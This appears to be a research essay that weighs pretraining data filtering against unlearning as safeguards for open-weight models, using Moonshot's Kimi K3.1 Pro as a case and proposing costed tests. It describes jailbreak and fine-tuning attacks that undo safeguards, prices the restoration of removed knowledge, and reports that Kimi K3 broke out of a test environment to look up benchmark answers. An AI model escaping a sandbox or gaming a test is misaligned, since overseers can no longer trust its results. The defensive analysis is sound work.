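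Making models prompt-proof would help companies with hosted models the most. Outsiders usually can't change a hosted model's weights, so their main way to attack it is to ask it questions. If asking failed, the company could relax its classifiers in that subject and turn away fewer biologists with harmless questions. It couldn't switch the classifiers off, because a user could still paste in papers or have the model search for them. An open-weight developer could truthfully say that people who download the model and only ask it questions will learn nothing dangerous, but it would probably publish the same models as before. Governments would get a standard that an examiner could easily check with some questions and jailbreaks. An amateur attacker would have to learn fine-tuning, find the right documents, or wait for someone to upload a copy with the knowledge restored.

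If models could withstand cheap attacks, an open-weight developer that had held a model back because anyone could retrain it might release it. Companies that host their models would benefit too, because many of them sell fine-tuning as a service, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used such services to break safeguards. Governments could require evidence that, for example, restoring a model's virology knowledge costs at least $100,000, much as safes are rated by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with power tools. An attacker would then need money, well-chosen text and somebody who can train models.

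Full robustness on a subject would remove the main misuse argument against publishing weights, and an attacker would have to use another model or do without. Governments would have a safeguard worth making compulsory, and their problem would become getting every developer to adopt it. Hosted companies could treat their classifiers for that subject as a backup. But legitimate users would lose the most under this grade of robustness, since a model that can't reason about virology papers is no use to a virologist. Companies would have to serve those users separately, perhaps with switchable modules for trusted users. O'Brien is asking for this grade when he calls for a robust solution, and it is the grade for which dual use is the biggest problem.

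All of this assumes a human attacker. If the danger is an AI system pursuing its own goals, the lower grades of robustness matter less, because a system that can search the internet can look up what it lacks. Full robustness might make such a system worse at particular tasks, such as evading the people who monitor it, but the benefit would last only until the system could work out the missing knowledge itself.

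### How much harm one developer can avert

Even a fully robust model protects nobody from other models. An attacker who finds that one model lacks the knowledge can switch to the next, so a safeguard averts harm only until an unfiltered model of equal ability appears. In symbols,

harm averted = s × h × T

where h is the marginal risk of an unfiltered release, counted as extra harm per month. The share of that harm the safeguard prevents is s, and T is the number of months until someone publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard.

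Suppose an unfiltered release would cause 10 expected deaths a month. The table shows how many of those deaths a safeguard would prevent if the next unfiltered model came out after 5 months or after 12 months. All the numbers are invented.

| Grade of success | Share of harm prevented | Deaths averted, 5 months | Deaths averted, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-proof | 0.30 | 15 | 36 |
| Cheap-attack-proof | 0.60 | 30 | 72 |
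| Fully robust | 0.95 | 47.5 | 114 |

With a 5-month lead, even a perfect safeguard could avert at most 50 deaths. A model that resists only prompting but has a 12-month lead averts more deaths than one that resists cheap attacks but has a 5-month lead. Persuading a rival to filter could therefore be worth more than inventing a better method, which is a problem for researchers who are much better at inventing methods. T can also end early. If someone uploads a restored copy after two months, the safeguard has already provided most of its benefit.

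A delay is worth much more when defenders are about to finish building a defence. If people would go on using models of this ability for three years and nobody built any defences, the total would be 360 deaths, and averting 30 of them would be a reduction of 8%. If defenders instead dealt with the threat 8 months after the release, the total without filtering would be 80 deaths, and averting the same 30 would be a reduction of 38%.

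Nobody measures T directly. The nearest published figures are for the gap between open-weight and hosted models, which is how long an ability stays available only through a company that can monitor its use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public hosted model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Several flagship releases since 2024 had trailed by two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when its weights came out, and by 93 days on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

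The gap looks wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, compared hosted models with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the group's cybersecurity index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet, so the gap may be smaller now. In the summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

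Public test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post from the spring, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail hosted ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lead of hosted models in a dangerous subject could therefore be longer than Raschka's figures suggest.

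But an open-weight developer deciding whether to filter needs to know how far ahead it is of other open-weight developers. Raschka estimates that the Chinese and American leaders are about three months apart. If Moonshot removed a subject perfectly and Amazon removed nothing, Moonshot's filter might avert harm for roughly that long. Three months is probably an overestimate, because other Chinese developers are also close behind Moonshot, and one of them seems to have been ahead in hacking already.

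### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's October release is the closest thing to a real trial. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the company did. Moonshot noticed that the model improved steadily at finding and exploiting software flaws during later training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight version, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

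It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model had three attempts at each task and succeeded if it made the target run code the model chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

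| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or 17%. That is a small effect given that the company removed security material at two stages, and Maier is right that 81% is a lot of hacking ability to give to anyone with a fast enough computer.

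The marginal effect is smaller still. Attackers could already download DeepSeek's open-weight model, which solved 85.7% of the tasks. The version without removals solved 90.5%, so publishing it would have raised the best available score by 4.8 points. The removals prevented that by lowering the score to 81%, but the part of the drop below 85.7% achieved little while DeepSeek's model was available. This inference relies heavily on one company's test, and two models with similar scores may be good at different tasks. But it shows why a developer acting alone can prevent little further harm once its model scores below another that attackers can download.

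Moonshot met its own standard, which was not to publish weights that extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. According to Maier, the company says the model is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. As hosted models improve, the same standard would allow Moonshot to publish models that are increasingly capable of hacking, as long as they stay a few months behind. Moonshot openly defends this, arguing that such abilities should spread gradually.

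The result is also weaker evidence about filtering pretraining data than the headlines suggest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. It apparently started from a model already trained on whatever security text was in K3's pretraining data, so the removals affected only the later training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning, which is a much stronger intervention. A model trained on filtered text throughout might lose more capability.

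Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A commenter had earlier told O'Brien to expect a weaker model under the same name. This now looks unlikely, since Raschka rates the published model as level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Outsiders tested the model's refusals within days. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. With the same short text added to every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. The refusals therefore give almost no protection, and any protection must come from what the model doesn't know. The test can't show how much the removals contributed, because that would take a comparison with the version trained without them, which Moonshot has but hasn't released. No outside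 test of the removals seems to have appeared by early December.

British and American government institutes set a precedent for a good outside test in July, when they examined Kimi K3's cyberattack ability before anyone had removed anything from it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. TechInformed reported that K3 never managed to run code of its choosing in 41 tasks involving the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average. CAISI, the American institute, added that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. If the institutes repeated these tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, they could at least show whether the jump from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's own test was real.

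### What defenders could do with the time

A few months are valuable in software because defenders can finish useful work in that time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Anyone can read the published fix and work out what was wrong. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies can close this gap by shipping fixes faster, but to do so they have to reorganise how they release software. They would probably rather do that before the next open-weight model makes the attacks cheaper.

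Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of serious flaws that people had started calling "Black October". He guessed that a lot of patching was happening out of public view, and he took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. He also expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. A three-month delay during that rise is worth having.

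Security agencies don't seem to expect more than a delay. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. If so, filtering can still postpone some attacks, but it would be a mistake for an organisation to put off its own security fixes because a developer has filtered a model.

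Removing security knowledge also weakens defenders who use the same model. One commenter on O'Brien's posts thought AI currently favoured the defence, because a model can find and patch a flaw more easily than it can find one and build a working attack. The commenter added that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously trying to secure. Moonshot makes a related point about old software that rarely gets a security review. A small organisation that depends on such software may have only a free model to help it, so a thorough filter would hurt it more than it would hurt a bank with its own security team.

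Biology is nearly the reverse. A three-month delay changes little there, because developing a vaccine or getting every DNA supplier to screen its orders can take years. Yet removal works best in biology, because so much of the knowledge comes from measurements that a model can't derive. A short delay is therefore most useful where filtering is weakest. Only a long delay would help in biology, and that would require nearly all the leading open-weight developers to filter, so agreement among them matters more there than any technical improvement.

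The formula leaves out two benefits. One is that if the popular models lack the knowledge, fewer people have easy access to it, even after an obscure unfiltered model appears, because many people don't look for alternatives. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone was getting more than 3 million downloads a month. Someone who acts on impulse will probably use whichever model is already on their computer. The effect is greater for amateurs than for organised groups, who would look for the best tool.

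The other benefit is that open release could continue. Outside researchers can inspect open-weight models in ways that no company allows with its hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek-R1 as an example. O'Brien also values open-weight models as a source of AI labour for safety researchers, in case access to hosted models becomes scarce. AISI calls the misuse risk "persistent and irreversible", as The Decoder reports, but also lists benefits for ordinary users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on no provider being able to shut it down.

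Governments may not tolerate the risk for ever. Baptista reports that in October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that find software flaws. A developer that publishes weights worldwide has an obvious reason to show that its model isn't that sort of tool. If a credible filter were the reason a government decided against a broad ban on open weights, researchers would benefit for years, even if a rival soon caught up.

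### False assurance

A filter can do harm if people think it works better than it does. In the table, the developer would have published the model anyway, so any harm the filter prevented was a gain. But a developer that trusts the filter might publish a model it would otherwise have withheld. Any harm the filter then fails to prevent would not have happened without it.

Let p be the probability that the developer would have held the model back without the filter. Ignoring the benefits of the release itself,

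net harm averted = (1 − p) × s × h × T − p × (1 − s) × h × T = (s − p) × h × T

The filter reduces harm on balance only if the share of harm it prevents (s) is larger than the chance that it caused the release (p). Suppose p is 0.4 and the developer believes its model resists cheap attacks, which would make s 0.6. With the earlier numbers, the developer expects the filter to avert 0.2 × 10 × 5 = 10 deaths. If the model actually resists only prompt attacks, s is 0.3 and the filter adds 5 deaths. A company acting in good faith could make this mistake by testing its model with prompts and forgetting about fine-tuning.

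In the discussion of O'Brien's posts, one commenter accused some companies of filtering data for marketing. O'Brien replied that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or advertising a safety measure that had weak results. Moonshot had reasons to want good publicity. Constantin notes that the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that its model Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

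But the accusation doesn't fit the evidence very well. Moonshot published the comparison that makes its filter look weak, along with DeepSeek's score, which shows how little difference the filter made to what attackers could get. A company that only wanted praise could have announced that it had removed the dangerous data and stopped there, as others have more or less done. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison. Doing so would be easy and useful, and would make filtering for show much harder.

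Governments can create false assurance on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. A law that required filtering today could easily lock in a weak measure. Developers would run a keyword list over their data, officials would record the model as filtered, and anyone with a little money and the right research papers could put the knowledge back. It seems safer to require developers to publish how well their filters worked, including after an outsider has tried to undo them, because that requirement would still be useful if the methods turned out to work poorly.

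Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K3, so it would probably have published Kimi K3.1 Pro with or without the removals. For Moonshot, p is close to zero, and even a small reduction is a gain. The risk of false assurance is greater with a company that has always kept its best models on its own servers and then publishes one because of a good filtering result.

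## Which results should change the ranking

Few researchers on either side have said in advance what would change their minds about knowledge shaping. Stephen Casper came close in 2023, when he listed what a model without bioterrorism knowledge should fail at and what it should still pass. Maiwald and colleagues initially expected larger protein models to relearn viral proteins from fewer tokens, and reported that they were wrong. One commenter on O'Brien's posts wrote that an event with fewer than 10 million deaths wouldn't be important enough to make them consider changing careers, so a filter that stopped every ordinary cyberattack probably wouldn't change that person's mind.

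### How far one result should move different people

Take the claim that thorough filtering would keep a frontier-sized model well behind an unfiltered one in a dangerous subject. A supporter gives it an 80% chance of being true and a sceptic gives it 20% (all the probabilities here are invented). Someone then trains filtered and unfiltered models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the filtered ones fall further behind as size increases. Both people think this result had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true, and a 30% chance if it's false, since the trend might hold up to 70 billion parameters and then break. Bayes' rule says

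new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true) / (chance if it is false)

The fraction is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The supporter's odds rise from 4:1 (80%) to 12:1 (92%), and the sceptic's rise from 1:4 (20%) to 3:4 (43%). So the sceptic moves 23 percentage points and the supporter only 12.

If the gap had shrunk instead, the fraction would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. The supporter would have fallen from 80% to 36% and the sceptic from 20% to 3%. The supporter's drop would have been larger because they thought this result less likely.

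A person may change their belief in a claim without changing their ranking. Suppose each person scores filtering by multiplying the probability they give the claim by the good filtering would do if the claim were true, and the best rival agenda scores 3. A third person gives the claim the same probability as the supporter but thinks other developers' unfiltered models would cancel nine-tenths of the benefit.

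| Person | Good done if the claim is true | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 10 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Sceptic about large models | 10 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Sceptic because of rival models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Only the person who doubted that filtering would work on large models should now rank it above the rival agenda. The third person never doubted that filtering works, so evidence about scaling shouldn't change their ranking.

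Some results should barely change anyone's ranking. One example would be another experiment in which filtering removes medical knowledge from a model with a billion parameters. Supporters expect this to work, and so do most sceptics, because their doubts are about large models. If the chance of success is 95% on the supporters' view and 90% on the sceptics' view, the fraction is 1.06, and both people's estimates move by less than one percentage point.

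### Why small models and multiple-choice tests persuade few doubters

Small models are often too weak to show what a filter removed. When Rathi and Radford tested models on medical exams, those below the largest size scored too low, even without filtering, to show whether filtering had worked. The 1.8-billion-parameter models also did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so Rathi and Radford switched to a selection of educational pages.

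Glarou and Jaggi measured how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can change while its exam score stays near chance. This measure is more sensitive, but a doubter can fairly reply that a model isn't dangerous if it gives the right answer slightly more probability and still gets the question wrong.

Loss on technical text is also an imperfect measure of technical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a document-filtered model with a billion parameters on PubMed articles, and it matched the unfiltered model's loss on such articles after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, so the model probably learned in large part what PubMed articles look like.

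Multiple-choice exams can make two very different filters look alike. In Rathi and Radford's exams, models trained with document filtering and token filtering both scored around chance, and only the written answers showed how much knowledge document filtering had left in the model.

Proxy domains are also larger than dangerous ones. Glarou and Jaggi discarded a fifth of their training text to remove medicine. A hazardous speciality takes up far less of the internet, and filtering out a few documents among millions is harder than discarding 20% of the text.

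The attacks in these experiments can be unrepresentative too. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model, regardless of size, on about half a million tokens of forbidden text. The larger models resisted better, but the researchers acknowledge that this is partly because the attack was smaller relative to those models' original training.

Even a perfect measurement of lost knowledge wouldn't show how much the danger had fallen. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet links their models' scores to biological risk. Barez and colleagues think simple measures of unlearning are useful for tracking progress but unsuitable for safety decisions, because people can extract knowledge in many ways and a few measures won't cover them all.

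Small experiments are still the cheapest way to find out which filters deserve a larger trial. Negative results can also be persuasive, because a supporter of filtering who saw good filters stop working at 3 billion parameters would have to reconsider.

### Five tests

Each test in this table addresses a crux of the disagreement. The thresholds are judgement calls, and anyone who prefers different ones should choose them before seeing the results. The costs use the earlier round numbers of $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

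| Test | Should raise the priority | Should lower the priority | Who could run it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering on models of 10 to 70 billion parameters | The gap holds or grows with size, and survives reinforcement learning | The gap shrinks at each step up in size, or reinforcement learning closes more than half of it | An AI company, or a public institute with a supercomputer | $5 million |
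| Restoring an ability in a large filtered model | A team with no specialist in the subject needs more than $100,000 | Such a team needs less than $1,000 | The British and American government institutes | $0.5 million to $1 million |
| Long reasoning by a filtered model | More than half of the gap remains, even with search | Less than a quarter of the gap remains without search | Any group with access to suitable models | Under $100,000 |
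| Trial of people using filtered and unfiltered agents | Filtering removes at least half of the uplift | Filtering removes less than a tenth of it | A government institute with a university | $0.3 million to $1.2 million |
| Unlearning that survives retraining | Forgotten facts stay forgotten after retraining on related ones | A well-funded open competition produces no winner | A university group | $20,000, plus any prize |

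Results between the thresholds should leave most people roughly where they were.

### Filtering on much larger models

A public scaling study would train filtered and unfiltered pairs at, say, 10, 30 and 70 billion parameters. It would remove hazardous biology and one harmless proxy, and test both with questions that the models have to answer in their own words. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, a model with N parameters takes

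6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations

That comes to about $25,000 for a model with 10 billion parameters, $225,000 for 30 billion and $1.2 million for 70 billion, so the three pairs would cost about $3 million. Real models train on far more text relative to their size. Training another pair with 10 billion parameters on 30 times as much text would show whether that matters and would cost another $1.5 million. The largest run would still use only about 1/850 of the computing power used to train a frontier model, compared with about 1/22,000 for the *Deep Ignorance* models.

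The study should continue through reinforcement learning, because later training might restore some of what the filter removed. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether such training would strengthen or erode the separation they achieved. Maiwald and colleagues have an early hint from work on proteins. They trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so filtering still had an effect. But a developer who tested the filtered model only right after pretraining would have underestimated what it could do after further training.

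Casper and colleagues argue that the most useful research on this question would test realistic changes to the training data of frontier models. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a study. Roland and colleagues' series stops at 5 billion parameters, and Moonshot tested only one model size, though a far larger one.

Outsiders might not need to wait for a company to do this alone. Maiwald and colleagues used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British supercomputer, and Anthropic helped provide the computing power for Roland and colleagues' scaling experiments.

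### The cost of restoring an ability

An independent restoration test would give several teams a large filtered model and budgets from $100 to $100,000. The testers would record spending on data, staff and computing, and would count a restoration as successful only if the model kept its general abilities. At least one team should have good engineers but nobody trained in the filtered subject. That team should have to find its own training text instead of receiving a ready-made dataset, because finding the right text may be the hardest part for them.

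Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model, with 3 billion parameters, for between $47 and $79 of computing. Between their two largest sizes, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If language models behaved the same way, restoring one with 70 billion parameters would take $1,100 to $1,800 of computing. This is a bold extrapolation from proteins to text, but it could be tested.

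Glarou and Jaggi's method repeatedly pushes a model away from medical text during pretraining. Restoring their largest model then took 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone, but the whole attack would still take only about half a minute on one chip. By the end of a longer attack, the model had lost its advantage over a token-filtered one on medical questions. But if the twentyfold increase carried over to a 70-billion-parameter model, the $1,100 to $1,800 would become $22,000 to $36,000, which might deter some people.

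Kimi K3.1 Pro is the obvious model to start with. Maier describes it as built on the same base as a predecessor with 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody outside the developer seems to have published a restoration test of it. Training it on 300 million tokens, the number used to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models, would cost at most about $10,500, and less in practice because this kind of model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The testers would pay much more in total, since they would have to try many settings.

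The British and American institutes have the right experience. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Moonshot would need to give them private access to the version trained without the removals so they could run both versions on the same benchmark. They should also keep any restored model private, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their weights and fine-tuning code.

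If filtered knowledge proves easy to restore, anyone who values filtering as protection for open-weight models should rank filtering lower, but O'Brien would see one more reason to fund tamper-resistance research. Because hacking is especially hard to filter, a bad result for Kimi should be weaker evidence against filtering in biology.

### Long reasoning, with and without search

Researchers could test whether a model can rebuild missing knowledge by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same problems and varying how long each may reason, from 1,000 tokens to a million. They would run each test with and without a search tool, and keep questions whose answers follow from general principles separate from questions that depend on measurements.

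Researchers should track how much of the original gap between the unfiltered and filtered models remains after long reasoning. Suppose the unfiltered model solves 70% of the problems after a short time and the filtered one 30%. If long reasoning raises those scores to 75% and 65%, a quarter of the 40-point gap remains. If the gap shrank this way only on questions whose answers can be derived, filtering should rank lower for cybersecurity but keep its place for virology.

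Graders should check whether an answer works instead of comparing it with the one the filter removed. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has forgotten one way to make a substance may find another. Graders should also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is recalling something the filter missed, since that would be a failure of the filter and little evidence of whether the model can rebuild the removed knowledge.

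This is cheap once the models exist. A thousand problems, with ten attempts at each, an average of 100,000 tokens per attempt and four conditions, would take 4 billion tokens and cost $8,000 at $2 per million. Getting a suitable pair of models is harder. Zhao and colleagues' rediscovery experiment used small models and unlearning, and the public *Deep Ignorance* models are too weak to benefit much from a million tokens of reasoning. The scaling study would supply better models.

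### People with filtered and unfiltered agents

O'Brien's change of mind depends on the claim that agents help even people who already have the information. A controlled trial could test that directly by asking volunteers without medical training to work through difficult case files and propose a diagnosis and treatment for doctors to grade. The organisers would randomly give each volunteer an agent trained without medical text, an otherwise identical unfiltered agent, or no agent. All volunteers would have the same search tools.

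Let N be the success rate without an agent, F with the filtered agent and U with the unfiltered one. Then

share of uplift removed = (U − F) / (U − N)

If the rates were 20% with no agent, 50% with the filtered agent and 60% with the unfiltered one, filtering would have removed 10 of the 40 points of uplift, or 25%. Without the no-agent group, we couldn't tell whether those 10 points were nearly all of the uplift or very little of it.

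Such trials need a lot of people. For the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number in each group is about

7.85 × [F(1 − F) + U(1 − U)] / (U − F)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 60% takes about 95 people per group, and detecting one between 50% and 60% takes nearly 390. At $1,000 a person, a trial with three groups would cost from under $300,000 to about $1.2 million, depending on which difference it is meant to detect. A trial with 20 people per group is too small to detect either difference reliably, so a finding of "no significant difference" shouldn't change anyone's mind.

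This result should matter most to people who care about misuse, because it measures help to a person instead of a score. If filtering removed at least half of the uplift even when the agent had search, O'Brien would have good reason to restore much of the priority he took from filtering. No such trial of filtered agents seems to have appeared in 2026.

### Unlearning that survives retraining

Deeb and Roger have already designed the last test. The tester retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about the others. A new method should pass this test on facts the model learned in pretraining, since success on facts added by fine-tuning has been misleading. After retraining, the model should do no better on the remaining facts than a model that never knew them, and its general ability should drop by no more than a point or two.

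Someone other than the method's inventor should run the test, using several kinds of retraining. Deeb and Roger tried and failed to reproduce one earlier claim of unlearning that resists fine-tuning. The test should also include a model known to retain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger made one by teaching a model facts in some layers and applying unlearning only to others, and their test detected the hidden facts.

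If a removal method passed the test, that would be a good reason to rank removal above filtering for hosted models, because a developer could fix a finished model without repeating pretraining. It would matter less for open-weight models, because users can teach them the facts again. One more failure should hardly change anyone's ranking after so many. A large prize that went unclaimed for two years would be better evidence that the problem is too hard to deserve more money.

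### What the tests leave open

Experiments can't settle two of the cruxes: whether developers would do this work without extra safety researchers, and whether an unfiltered rival will appear three months later. The relevant evidence is what companies do. If several leading open-weight developers started to publish comparisons like Moonshot's, one more researcher who only urges companies to filter would add less, but each filter would avert more harm because attackers would have fewer alternatives.

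A funder who could run only one test should probably choose restoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are public and the results could come within months. The scaling study costs the most, but it would also produce the models needed for the reasoning test and the human trial. Excluding a prize for unlearning, all five tests would cost roughly $7 million, less than the $10 million that respondents to the 2025 expert survey were asked to imagine spending on a single area.
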